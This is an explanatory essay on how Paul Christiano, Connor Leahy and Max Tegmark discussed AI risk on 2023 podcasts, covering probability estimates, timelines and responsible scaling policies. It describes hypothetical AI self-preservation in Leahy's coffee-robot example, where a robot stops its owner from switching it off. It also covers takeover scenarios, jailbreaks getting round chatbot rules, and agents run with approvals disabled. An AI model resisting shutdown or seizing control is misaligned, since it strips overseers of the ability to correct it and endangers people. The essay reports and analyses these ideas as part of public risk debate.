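# How Paul Christiano, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark presented AI risk on podcasts in 2023

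## The speakers, the shows and the events of 2023

In 2023 Paul Christiano, Connor Leahy and Max Tegmark each gave long podcast interviews about the danger that advanced artificial intelligence might pose to humanity. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, already had about 100 million users, and hosts who normally covered finance or history wanted guests who could explain what it meant. The three men agreed that the danger was serious but presented it differently. Christiano gave probabilities and attached conditions to them. Leahy spoke as though the emergency had already begun, and Tegmark argued for a six-month halt in training the most powerful systems.

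Those descriptions are only rough. Bankless' nearly two-hour *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023) includes about five minutes on whether to pause AI. Policy also came up in *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy*, where David Hoffman (2023) summarised Leahy as thinking that government regulation was the easiest and most effective way to buy time.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do. Superintelligence means AI that would outdo any person, and human civilisation as a whole, at every mental task.

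Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers train modern AI systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line. In training, the billions of numbers that make up a neural network are adjusted automatically until its outputs score well. Good scores do not show what the system will do in situations that training never covered, and researchers in 2023 could learn very little about its behaviour by examining the numbers.

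An AI takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world against people's wishes, whether or not most people die. P(doom) is a half-joking term for a person's estimate of the probability of a disastrous outcome from AI. Speakers differ on what counts as disastrous, so someone who puts the chance of takeover at 30%, and thinks a third of takeovers would kill most people, can truthfully give a p(doom) of either 30% or 10%.

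### The three speakers

Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and completed a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017. From 2017 to 2021 he worked at OpenAI, where he led the team responsible for aligning language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, so on the podcasts Christiano was criticising the direction of a field that relied on a method he had helped to invent. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He worked there on theoretical problems such as how to get a model to reveal the information it has learned, and a team at the centre tested new models for dangerous abilities.

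Leahy learned the subject by building models. In 2019, as a student, he built a system in his dormitory room for training a model like OpenAI's GPT-2, while OpenAI was withholding the full version. The following year he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to make an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. In June 2021 they released GPT-J, then the largest open model of that type. Leahy co-founded Conjecture, an alignment research company, in March 2022 and was its chief executive throughout 2023. The biography in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) presents his move from EleutherAI to Conjecture as a shift from open-source volunteering to full-time, closed-source work.

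Tegmark, a Swedish-American professor of physics at MIT, first became known as a scientist for his work in cosmology. He turned to machine learning in the 2010s, and many general readers knew him from *Life 3.0*, his 2017 book about possible futures with AI. In 2014 he and four others, including the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, started the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Tegmark was its president when it published the open letter asking for a pause. Neither Christiano nor Leahy ran an advocacy organisation at the time.

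### The shows

Bankless, hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, is a show about cryptocurrency and, in the words of its opening, "internet money and internet finance". Its AI interviews of 2023 ran from a little over an hour and a half to nearly two hours, and paying subscribers heard most of them a few days early. Few listeners, and neither host, knew much about AI alignment, but listeners did know some concepts that helped them follow the interviews. When a guest used the efficient market hypothesis (roughly, that prices already reflect what any ordinary investor knows) to explain superintelligence, Adams told him "We're all crypto investors here". Listeners also knew the word Moloch, a name for competition that pushes everyone towards a result nobody wants.

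Dwarkesh Patel started his podcast, first called The Lunar Society, in 2020 while studying computer science at the University of Texas. It covers AI, science and history, and Patel argues with his guests at a technical level and at great length. The post *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast* includes Patel's summary of one interview, in which he spent four hours looking for reasons why AI might not kill everyone.

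Lex Fridman, a computer scientist, had the largest audience of the four. He has interviewed scientists, company founders, athletes, artists and politicians since 2018, usually for two or three hours, and his YouTube channel has millions of subscribers. Spencer Greenberg's Clearer Thinking, which he describes as "the podcast about ideas that matter", is smaller. Greenberg likes to raise the common objections to a claim one by one, as he did with Leahy. A week before Leahy's episode, in Clearer Thinking's *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), the investor Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had instead discussed what might be gained by speeding AI up.

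The variety of hosts makes the three men harder to compare. A guest who sounds cautious under four hours of technical questioning might sound blunter in front of cryptocurrency investors. Of the four shows, only Bankless interviewed two of the three, Christiano in April and Leahy in June, so those episodes make the fairest comparison, although the Bankless audience had by then already heard from a guest gloomier than either.

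### Yudkowsky on Bankless

Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on AI risk for about twenty years, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he helped to found. Adams and Hoffman invited him on to talk about ChatGPT and alignment, and planned to finish on cryptocurrency. He told them that ChatGPT was not smart enough to pose this kind of danger. His argument was about later systems, and he based it on an analogy with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's next move but can predict that Stockfish will win. Yudkowsky said that people likewise cannot predict how a superintelligence would act, but can predict that it would get what it wanted. He added that it could use the atoms people are made of for something else.

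Adams asked why the developers could not simply make the AI want something nice. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had shaped humans over millions of generations solely for spreading their genes, yet humans had no idea what genes were and went on to invent condoms. He argued that selecting hard for one outcome does not produce a mind that wants that outcome, and he expected the training of neural networks to go no better. Scientists usually overcome this sort of difficulty by failing and trying again, but he thought the first serious failure with AI would kill everyone.

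He offered almost no grounds for hope. A good outcome, he said, "looks like me being wrong". He had little faith in politics and no advice for listeners beyond not making things worse, though five weeks later, in *Time* magazine, he called for an international ban on large training runs. When asked how long people had, he said it could be three years or fifteen, and that he could not really see it taking fifty.

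The hosts dropped the rest of their agenda. In an introduction recorded afterwards, Adams warned people not to listen unless they were ready for an existential crisis. He admitted that the answers had caught him unprepared and that he did not know enough to disagree. He said he valued Yudkowsky's frankness as a patient might value "the honesty of their doctor telling them that their illness is terminal". He had made the same comparison during the interview, asking, "Okay, doc, how long do we have?" Hoffman took it more lightly, at least at first, and said he was the sort of person who shrugs and gets on with life. By April, Adams was telling Bankless listeners that both hosts had gone through a crisis.

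The Bankless hosts released the interview on 20 February as *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). The next day they released *DEBRIEF* (2023), half an hour of their own reactions. They normally kept such recordings for subscribers, but made this one free to everyone, writing that "the fate of humanity might depend on it".

The episode drew several responses. A month later the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) to address Yudkowsky's specific arguments, because he had seen people complain that optimists never did. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, described himself as taken aback, "like many people", and went to Hanson for a second opinion. One listener wrote in *A strange and interesting podcast on AI, AI Doom, and the future* (2023) that the hosts knew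 about crypto and not about AI, "so they got blindsided". That is fair, and Adams had said much the same of himself. Their alarm is therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's argument, since neither host could test it, and better evidence of how such an argument can affect intelligent people who hear it for the first time.

### Second opinions

Near the end of the interview, Adams had asked who else he and Hoffman should consult. Yudkowsky first named Christiano, as the person who disagreed with him and had a coherent technical view. He expected Christiano to have more trouble explaining himself in concrete terms. He also suggested Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University with whom he had argued about AI for more than a decade.

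The hosts went to Hanson first. In Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), he replied that Yudkowsky's scenario required many assumptions to hold together. One AI system among many must try to improve itself and find a better way of doing so than any other developer has. The method must work across a very wide range of tasks and keep working through many rounds of improvement, though Hanson said most innovations are narrow and soon run out. The system's owners must fail to notice. The system must also change from a tool into an agent with its own goals, and those goals must then change a great deal. Hanson thought each assumption was somewhat unlikely and the combination very unlikely. He worried more about regulation of AI than about AI itself.

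When Christiano appeared on Bankless a week later, listeners had already heard one guest say that humanity was almost certainly finished and another say that it probably was not. Hoffman listed the guests in that order when he announced the third interview in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*. Christiano's estimate might have sounded shocking on its own but could seem moderate alongside theirs, and some of his reputation as the measured voice of 2023 may come from appearing after them.

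### The sequence

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 February | Yudkowsky on Bankless |
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter |
| 13 April | Tegmark on the Lex Fridman Podcast |
| 17 April | Hanson on Bankless |
| 24 April | Christiano on Bankless |
| 30 May | Researchers and company heads publish a joint statement on extinction risk |
| 22 June | Leahy on Clearer Thinking |
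| 26 June | Leahy on Bankless |
| 31 October | Christiano on the Dwarkesh Podcast |

The Bankless dates are those of general release. Subscribers could hear Hanson on 15 April, Christiano on 22 April and Leahy on 23 June.

Tegmark's institute published a letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Both Tegmark and Leahy signed it. Tegmark spoke to Fridman about three weeks later, when he still had the proposal to defend, so he could be expected to talk mainly about it.

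Leahy's two interviews came after 30 May, when hundreds of people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In February, Yudkowsky had told the Bankless hosts that the leaders of the major laboratories seemed openly contemptuous of such worries. By June, Leahy could talk about companies that were still building AI after their chief executives had publicly acknowledged the danger.

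Christiano's long conversation with Patel came out on 31 October, the day before the British government opened the first international AI Safety Summit. Leahy was a guest at the summit, and in the weeks before it he pressed governments to halt AGI development.

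## Christiano: risk stated as probabilities

Adams and Hoffman turned to the risk of death just over nine minutes into Christiano's Bankless interview, in a chapter listed as "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". He put the chance of an AI takeover that left many or most people dead at 10 to 20%. He also said that the overall chance of "doom" soon after human-level AI arrived was closer to 50-50. The two figures seem to contradict each other, but Christiano explained in writing that they were answers to different questions.

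### The two figures on Bankless

Journalists handled the second figure differently. *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (Bove, 2023) and *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* (Al-Sibai) both quote Christiano as saying "maybe you're getting more up to" even odds of doom. Bove put the quote before the 10 to 20% figure, while Al-Sibai put it near the end and introduced it by saying that all bets are off once AI passes a human threshold. That introduction makes it look as if the risk rises from the lower figure to the higher one when human-level AI arrives. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* opens with a chance of about 50% that AI dooms humankind. Hoffman, who had heard the answer in person, gave his newsletter readers only the 10 to 20%, which he described as the chance of misalignment with a catastrophic outcome.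 None of them explained what Christiano meant by doom.

When the hosts asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Christiano said that Yudkowsky expected an extremely fast transformation once AI exists. He called his own view "a little bit less" extreme, as quoted by TechRadar. He imagined AI systems taking about a year to go from being a pretty big deal to speeding up change in general, with further acceleration after that. A year is very short for a government or a standards body, but this view still differs greatly from Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's argument depended on people getting no second try after the first serious failure. If the change takes a year and people can see it happening, developers may meet smaller failures first and correct some of them.

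Christiano thought AI would be most likely to kill people after they had already deployed it everywhere, and he contrasted this with an AI that "comes out of the blue and kills everyone". Bove took him to mean that society might come to depend on AI so heavily that it could not function without it. Christiano added that if all those systems were trying to kill people, they would certainly succeed. He was describing how vulnerable people would be by then, and left open whether the systems would try to kill them.

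The percentages took up little of the interview. The hosts moved on to timing within two minutes of the question about death, and starting about an hour in, they spent roughly thirty minutes on technical ways to reduce the risk. One was scalable oversight, in which people use AI systems to help them judge work that is too hard to check alone. Bankless billed the episode as an exploration of possible solutions.

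### The written estimates

On 27 April, three days after the general release, Christiano published a list of his estimates, explaining that he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them. He thought most of the confusion came from missing two distinctions. The first is between a bad future and one in which people die, since people can lose control of the future without dying. The second is between dying from the arrival of AI and dying soon afterwards of something else, since people could survive its arrival and then die in, for example, a war fought with weapons that AI had helped to invent.

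| Outcome | Chance | How the figure divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that people build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most people dead within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% through other causes |
| Humanity's future irreversibly damaged within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other failures |

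Christiano used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most people" to mean more than half. The three rows overlap, so adding them would count some outcomes more than once. The 11% in the second row is part of the 22% in the first, and both are part of the 46% in the third.

The first row separates two ways of losing control. In one, people build a system that takes over. In the other, the systems people build behave acceptably but go on to build smarter ones, and a takeover eventually follows. Christiano put the first kind at 15% and said that only this risk had much to do with his day job, which was to prevent it.

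Dividing the 11% by the 22% suggests that about half of the takeovers he imagined would kill most people. The 11% covers only the first ten years and the 22% has no time limit, but when a reader pointed this out, he replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years. He thought people might survive the other half of takeovers mainly because the AI systems could care about humans at least a little. He did not find this very comforting, and said that a world run by AI that cared so little about people would probably be bad for them.

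The remaining 15 points of the 46% cover failures with neither a takeover nor mass death, such as people driving themselves crazy during a period of very fast change or setting up a permanent dystopia. Christiano assumes that a disaster that killed most people would also ruin the future, so 20 of the 46 points cover outcomes in which most people die. The other 26 points, more than half of the total, cover outcomes in which the future is ruined but most people are still alive.

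The two podcast figures are consistent because they describe different outcomes. The 10 to 20% was for a takeover with many or most people dead, and Christiano's written figure for a takeover that kills most people is 11%. The 50-50 was for doom of any kind soon after human-level AI, and its nearest written equivalent is 46%. A reader who took the 50-50 as the chance that AI would kill nearly everyone more than doubled Christiano's 20% estimate of mass death from all causes.

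Christiano strongly warned that the numbers on the list were best guesses, meant to communicate what he believed and not based on a calibrated model. He did not recommend deferring to the 15%, and still less to the others. He also gave different numbers on different days, sometimes because of new evidence but usually because his belief was too vague to give a stable number. He might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He said readers should treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures". One significant figure would mean trusting the first digit of 22% and ignoring the second. Half a figure is partly a joke, but it roughly means that a reader can conclude something from the difference between 10% and 30% and nothing from the difference between 20% and 22%. He presumably kept the second digits so that the parts would add up.

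The list also left out some of the connections between outcomes. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* presents the estimates as flow diagrams, but the person who posted them cautioned that the specific flows were guesses.

All these estimates assumed that people would try to prevent a disaster. In replies to readers, Christiano said that if nobody tried, the chance of takeover by human-built systems would rise from 15% to about 50%. If nobody ever tried, even much later, he thought eventual takeover quite likely, perhaps 80 to 90%. He doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since a company that wants a product to work has some reason to keep it under control. Even so, 50% and 15% may be the most useful pair of numbers he gave, because the difference between them shows how much he thought people could reduce the risk by trying.

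### The forecasts on the Dwarkesh Podcast

Six months later, in the episode *Paul Christiano*, Patel questioned Christiano for just over three hours and kept asking where his numbers came from. Patel asked when there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that captures most of a star's energy. Christiano gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, the forecasts people usually quote from the interview. In his summary of the episode, Patel calls these "relatively modest timelines" without naming the event. Christiano found the wording of the question slightly odd, because building a Dyson sphere would depend on a civilisation's physical infrastructure as well as its AI. He took the question to be about roughly a billion times as much energy as all the sunlight falling on Earth.

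Christiano's figures are for a Dyson sphere, so anyone who reads them as forecasts for AGI will think he expected AGI later than he did. AI would have to take over much human work before industry could grow by a factor of a billion, and he thought that growth might take a couple of years. For a Dyson sphere by 2030, AI would therefore have to be doing human jobs within three or four years of the interview. He did not give a probability for AGI by 2030, but it must have been higher than the 15% he gave for a Dyson sphere.

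Christiano explained the 15% as a position between two extremes. AI systems were good at many things and improving quickly, so it was hard to name anything they would remain unable to do. But almost everything takes longer than people expect, and in October 2023 there was little proof that AI could do very useful intellectual work. He had no trend to extrapolate from, such as AI doing one valuable thing one year and a harder one the next.

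Patel then suggested talking about generations of models instead of years, with developers scaling up twice more, from GPT-4 to a GPT-6. Christiano took this to mean 10,000 to 100,000 times as much effective training compute (the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). He gave even odds that the result would be as capable as a human in the ways that mattered. He also gave even odds that a system that was smart enough would still need a great deal of tedious work, which he called "schlep", before it could do many jobs. This work might include gathering data and changing how offices operate. Together these odds left a one-in-four chance that such a system could do those jobs without that work. He lowered this figure further to allow for a slowdown, whether deliberate or caused by incompetence at putting AI to use, and for the chance that nobody would build a system that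 large in the next three or four years.

Patel asked why Christiano's forecast for 2040 was only 40% if there was an even chance of roughly human intelligence within four years. Christiano replied that "all these numbers are pretty made up". He said the 40% was six or nine months old, probably from before he had seen GPT-4 or even before ChatGPT came out. The guesses he had just given would imply about 60%, and he had no idea which figure he would endorse if he thought about it properly.

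That exchange supports both sides of the argument about putting numbers on forecasts. A forecast that can move by twenty points in under ten minutes is a poor basis for precise calculations. But Patel could find the inconsistency only because Christiano had stated each step as a probability. He could not have checked a statement that AGI might come fairly soon but could well take longer.

Patel also asked what evidence would move him to, say, 20% or 60%. Christiano said he would compare each new model's ability with what he had expected from another tenfold increase in training compute. He would also look at the economic value of AI. Once AI was doing real jobs, people could extrapolate from one automated job to the next, which he thought sounder than extrapolating from an impression of a chatbot to the automation of all research. But he expected that by the time the economic trend was clear,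 the world might be a year or two from "the end of days", so this better evidence might come too late to be much use.

Patel objected that economic value might be a bad guide even then. He suggested that chimpanzees that grew gradually smarter would earn nothing until they were nearly as capable as people, and then their value would rise sharply. Christiano doubted this. He thought a fully domesticated chimpanzee trying hard to be a good employee would be worth quite a lot well before it reached human intelligence. But he did expect a fairly abrupt change with AI, because the difference in intelligence between a chimpanzee and a human might be smaller than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A single new model could therefore jump across the whole range in which AI was useful but still weaker than people.

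Christiano's main technical reason for expecting delay was the difficulty of training models on long tasks. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and it can check its guess against every word in its training text. If a developer instead trained it to do an employee's job for a month, each attempt would take a month and produce one result, so the model would learn far less from the same amount of activity. Christiano said that, at worst, the cost of training might rise in proportion to the length of the task, which he called quite plausible.

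Christiano also gave an argument for shorter timelines. He had once made a rough comparison of evolution's products with human inventions, such as leaves with solar panels and muscles with motors, which he described as a pretty insane-seeming exercise. Evolution's versions were often better by a factor of around a thousand. Machine learning also needs far more data than a person does to learn a subject, and a gap of three or four orders of magnitude there would be in line with the other cases. If that is the whole gap, he said, human-level learning might need about 10<sup>27</sup> operations of training compute, which was "not so far" away.

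Christiano summed up his position by saying he had more sympathy with people who could not see how it would fail to happen within three years than with people who were sure it would not happen within eight. His tone was cautious, but most of the public in 2023 would have found his forecast startling.

### Questions he narrowed or declined

Patel opened the interview by asking for a concrete picture of a good world after AGI. Christiano said that "concrete" was the difficult part, because anyone who describes the distant future in detail ends up saying silly things. He also asked how good the world was supposed to be. He then described a world he thought achievable but far from ideal, in which people put their savings in an index fund while AI systems ran the companies and fought the wars for them. States and businesses would keep competing for a long time, and some form of strong world government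 might come much later.

Patel doubted that people would want to keep "gods who are enslaved forever", and asked what would convince Christiano that it was time to hand the future to AI. The question had some practical relevance because Christiano was then a member of the trust that would eventually choose most of Anthropic's board. Christiano answered that neither he nor Anthropic should decide that. When Patel asked him to forget about Anthropic and speak for himself, Christiano said that a hundred years would probably be too soon and that he would prefer people to improve by small steps and then decide. Patel then suggested that the answer would be to let society reflect for a while. Christiano agreed, and said he was not really ready for the question.

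Patel asked three or four times and never got a description of the AI that Christiano would trust, which is understandably frustrating. Christiano said he refused because companies might build very capable AI within a few years, whereas people would naturally take generations to decide whether to replace themselves, and he didn't want the pace of AI development to force that decision. Giving a detailed answer on the spot would have meant rushing the decision, which he had warned against.

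Christiano also acknowledged the limits of his knowledge in smaller ways. When Patel asked who should have access to advanced AI during the transition, he said that his job dealt with one small part of the problem and that he was speculating about the rest. He would start with areas where destruction is easier than defence, such as biological weapons, and restrict both the physical materials and the advice an AI could give. Persuasion seemed harder to regulate, because there is no clear line between helping someone make a case and helping them manipulate people. He expected such rules to last a long time but not for ever. When the discussion turned to how much information the human genome holds, which bears on how efficiently brains learn, he said he did not know much about biology and accepted a rough figure so that the conversation could continue.

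The usual description of Christiano as the hedging speaker least fits his advice to AI developers, which could be blunt. When Patel asked whether controlling intelligent AI systems might be wrong, Christiano said that nobody understood well when mistreating an AI would become a serious matter, and that he knew too little to dismiss the possibility even for existing systems. But he had no doubt about what a company should do if its systems might be persons: "plan A is to stop building such AI systems" until it understood what it was doing. He thought the worst policy would be to grant that they might be persons and still produce vast numbers of them for profit. He applied the same rule to safety. If a developer believes that its systems would rebel given the chance, it should mostly back off and not rely on being able to stop them. He compared building such systems to making a trillion people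 who would prefer to revolt.

Christiano repeatedly said he was uncertain about what AI systems are and when they will become powerful, but he was much firmer about what people should do if certain things turned out to be true. Seven months after the open letter, without being asked about a pause, he told listeners that companies ought to stop under some conditions.

### Whether he regretted RLHF

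Patel also raised the charge that Christiano had helped cause the problem. RLHF made language models more obedient, which also made them easier to sell. ChatGPT drew in users, money and competitors. If research meant to make AI safer also speeds up the development of more powerful AI, then alignment work is dual-use and could increase or reduce the danger.

In January 2023, Christiano had defended in writing his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020, saying he still stood behind his reasons for it. His reasons were that many plausible ways of aligning a stronger system involve people judging its behaviour, and that researchers needed a working version of the simplest method before they could study where it fails. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have gained less time than critics supposed, because models would have kept acquiring abilities that few people noticed, and the public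 would have discovered them later and more suddenly. He warned against assuming that all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment.

Christiano's defence depends on an estimate of how much RLHF hastened the race. That estimate is its weak point, because nobody can observe what would have happened if ChatGPT had come out a year later. People who think the effect was larger can accept the rest of his reasoning and still think the work did harm.

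### For and against the numbers

The best argument for stating risk as a number, as Christiano does, is that a number, unlike a general mood, is specific enough to be wrong. At one point he told Patel that something was "quite plausible", broke off to say he didn't know what he meant by that, considered a range from 50% to two thirds, and settled on 50%. Listeners may take "quite plausible" to mean anything from 10% to 80%, so two people can agree on the phrase while expecting very different things.

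Probabilities also help people see where they disagree. One reader of the April list put the chance of things going badly at 95% or more unless governments and society intervened effectively. Christiano compared this with his own 50% for a world that made no effort, and said the gap reflected a real difference between them. He had very little idea how serious the takeover problem would prove to be, and he was not persuaded by arguments that a serious problem was the strong default. He had just as little sympathy for people who were confident there was no problem. He told the reader that someone who was sure the problem was real and hard could reasonably double his estimates.

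A listener can do the same with timing. The 20% chance of mass death applies to the ten years after powerful AI arrives, whenever that may be. Someone who gives even odds that it will arrive by 2045, and otherwise accepts Christiano's estimate, should put the chance that it arrives by then and mass death follows within ten years at 10%. People can compare a figure like that with the risk of other dangers, such as nuclear war or a pandemic, but they should be cautious because researchers can estimate the danger of a pandemic partly from past ones, and no AI takeover has ever happened.

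This is the basis for the charge of false precision. When a weather forecaster says 20%, people can check whether it rained on about a fifth of such days. Christiano had no comparable record, and a figure like 46% looks calculated. His caveats were thorough, but listeners and journalists could easily forget or omit them. Bove's article, published six days after Christiano's list, quotes only the two figures from the podcast.

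Christiano replied that he gave the numbers to communicate his belief and had never claimed more for them. This completely answers the charge of dishonesty, but it is a weaker answer to the concern about what audiences take away, because a speaker who knows that people remember the number and forget the warning is partly responsible for the result. Writing out the full list was a sensible correction, though it reached people who read long posts about AI risk and probably few of those who had seen a headline.

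The other common objection is that nobody can act on such numbers. A government would have ample reason to act if the chance of most people dying were 5%, and it is hard to name a policy that makes sense at 20% but not at 10%. Christiano partly agreed, saying that whether the chance of everyone dying was 10%, 50% or 90% made little difference to his own priorities, though he thought it mattered. The estimates with and without any effort to prevent takeover are more useful here because they help in judging whether trying is worthwhile, though not in choosing what to try.

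### Responsible scaling policies

His practical proposal in the second half of 2023 was the responsible scaling policy, or RSP. Under an RSP, a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protections it must have in place before going further. If a model shows those abilities before the protections are ready, the developer stops training or releasing more powerful systems until they are. The Alignment Research Center's testing team had helped develop the idea, and Patel introduced Christiano as the person leading the push for companies to adopt it.

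Anthropic published the first RSP in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, based loosely on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed its existing models at the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Before releasing such a model, Anthropic would need much stronger security against theft, among other measures.

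An RSP avoids much of the difficulty with probabilities. A person who puts the chance of disaster at 1% and a person who puts it at 50% will not both agree to stop AI development today. Without first settling that difference, they might still agree that a company should stop if its model is easy to steal and can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The sceptic expects the promise to have little effect because the condition will not be met for a long time, while the worried person expects it to be met soon.

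In a written defence of RSPs in October 2023, Christiano called the risk from rapid AI development very large and said that even very good RSPs would not eliminate it. He thought a lasting worldwide pause, with effective enforcement and hardware controls, would reduce the risk further, but that it would be costly and politically difficult, and he did not want it to be the only option. He argued that RSPs could provide most of the benefit and win wider support. He also believed that voluntary policies would make effective regulation more likely by giving outsiders something specific to criticise, and said he would have had serious reservations about them if he had thought they made regulation less likely. Some critics were by then accusing RSP advocates of hiding how worried they were.

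But an RSP depends on testers noticing a dangerous ability in time, and Christiano's remarks to Patel show why they might not. If one generation of models can differ from the next by more than a human differs from a chimpanzee, a company that tests only finished models could go from a model well below a threshold to one well above it in one step. Anthropic's policy therefore required new tests each time effective training compute grew fourfold, including in the middle of a training run. Nobody could calculate in 2023 whether fourfold was a small enough step.

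## Leahy: urgency and plain assertion

Leahy spoke with Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking for more than an hour without giving his own probability of disaster. Greenberg began by asking why he thought AI could threaten humanity soon, and Leahy gave his basic case, which he called pretty simple, in a single answer. Greenberg then spent most of the interview raising common objections. Leahy could defend some parts of his case against them, but he mostly asserted others.

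### The argument

Leahy began by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Humans, unlike chimps, go to the moon, and they control the planet because intelligence lets them reshape their surroundings to get what they want. He said developers were on course to build machines that could do the same, and he saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level. A brain is limited in size and runs on 20 watts, while a computer can have more memory and its programs are easy to copy. More energy, knowledge and intelligence will help such a machine reach whatever goal it has. So by default, he said, a very intelligent system will disempower any other intelligent beings in its way.

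Instrumental convergence is researchers' term for the step from any goal to a need for resources. Leahy explained it with a deliberately silly example, an AI that likes building obelisks. The AI digs up mountains for the stone, and people object. They have nuclear weapons and might use them on the obelisks, so the AI gets rid of the people. It doesn't need to hate them, just as people who build a hydroelectric dam don't hate the ants in the valley.

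Greenberg pointed out that people want money too, and hardly any of them would end all life on Earth to get it. Leahy called this a really good question and answered partly that most people do not try very hard. They put some effort into a career or finding a partner and then settle, because for most of history an animal that wasted energy risked starving. He expected AI to be more like speedrunners, hobbyists who put enormous effort into finishing a video game a little faster. Developers train AI to get the highest score and have no reason to make it lazy.

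Leahy also said that most people dislike hurting others, but that other kinds of minds need not. He said an Olympic athlete would trample an ants' nest to win a gold medal, and he thought an AI would give people about as much thought as the athlete gives the ants. Greenberg preferred to say that people have many competing drives, such as protecting their children, which keep each other in check. Leahy agreed, and said nobody knew how to put such drives into a machine.

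Leahy's point about indifference is stronger than his comparison with speedrunners. The comparison assumes that a system trained to score well will itself pursue goals without limit, and Leahy gave little evidence for that. Yudkowsky had argued on Bankless that selecting hard for one outcome does not produce a mind that wants it. If he was right, training for high scores need not produce a system that pursues them without limit. Leahy accepted that a lazy AI was possible, but said that nobody knew how to build one. The argument from indifference requires only that an AI will not care about people unless something causes it to, and that developers cannot yet check whether it does. But Leahy did not consider Christiano's suggestion that AI systems might care about people at least a little.

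Greenberg also asked whether a really intelligent system would understand what people meant by their instructions. Leahy said it probably would, and that understanding was not the problem. ChatGPT could already explain well what its makers intended, but it ignored those intentions when a user gave it a jailbreak, a message written to get around its rules.

### Why not just turn it off?

Leahy had two answers to this, which he called "old school" and "new school". In the old one, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee as fast as possible. It breaks through a wall and runs over the cat, and its owner reaches for the off button. The robot works out that it can deliver the coffee only if the owner doesn't press the button, so it stops the owner, and it doesn't need a will to live to do so. This was one of his stock examples. He told it in nearly the same words in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode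 3*, where the robot also throws a grandmother out of the way.

His newer answer was "people won't do that". By June 2023, companies whose share prices depended on AI were building it into products that millions of people used, and hobbyists were running open models on their own computers. Greenberg added that if 90% of companies installed an off switch and 10% did not, the problem would remain. Leahy said people might not even notice that something had gone wrong, because they did not understand how the systems worked.

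The newer answer was more persuasive in 2023 because listeners could check it. The coffee robot was hypothetical, and a sceptic could reply that no sensible person would build one. Leahy could point out that people had connected GPT-4 to the internet within weeks of its release. But carelessness with a weak system doesn't prove that people would be equally careless with one that had already done serious damage. The answer also works better for open models than for GPT-4. OpenAI could switch off GPT-4 because it ran on computers the company controlled, but nobody could recall an open model once thousands of people had downloaded it.

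### How he talked

Leahy swore freely and even said "lol" aloud. Much of his humour was about how little caution people showed. Researchers had once worried that an AI might persuade someone to let it out of a sealed computer. But long before ChatGPT came out, he said, someone joined his Discord server and announced, with a "lol", that he had given a language model control of his own computer and it was trying to install software.

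Leahy's best story was about AutoGPT, a program that used GPT-4 as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions towards a goal. AutoGPT prompted the model for a plan, carried out the first step, such as a web search, then returned the result and prompted it for the next step. It could also save notes to a long-term memory. Leahy told it to do some impressive science. It selected cancer research as a promising area, picked a class of compounds and began searching for papers. He approved each command, but users could turn approvals off. When he first opened an early version, the prefilled example goal was to make as much money as possible, which he said a television satirist would have thought too obvious.

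He then said, seriously, that he expected the world to end because of systems like AutoGPT, but added that the existing version was too weak to be very dangerous.

Greenberg asked about people who say it might be for the best if AI replaced humanity. Leahy gave a practical answer, a sympathetic one and a true one. The practical answer was that society has prisons for people who want to kill others. The sympathetic answer was that most people who talk this way are in pain, and he told a story about a blogger who stopped writing that humanity deserved to die after doctors cured her chronic illness. The true answer was a two-word obscenity. His opinion was clear, though the sympathetic answer was kinder than his reputation might suggest.

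Leahy used numbers mostly for emphasis. He was willing to bet that 99% of AI researchers from twenty years earlier, given a description of GPT-4, would have called it AGI. He meant nearly all of them, and did not base the figure on a survey. When he talked about timing, he usually pointed to the present. When asked why the threat was near, he began with "look around", and he described 2023 as the last calm before the storm.

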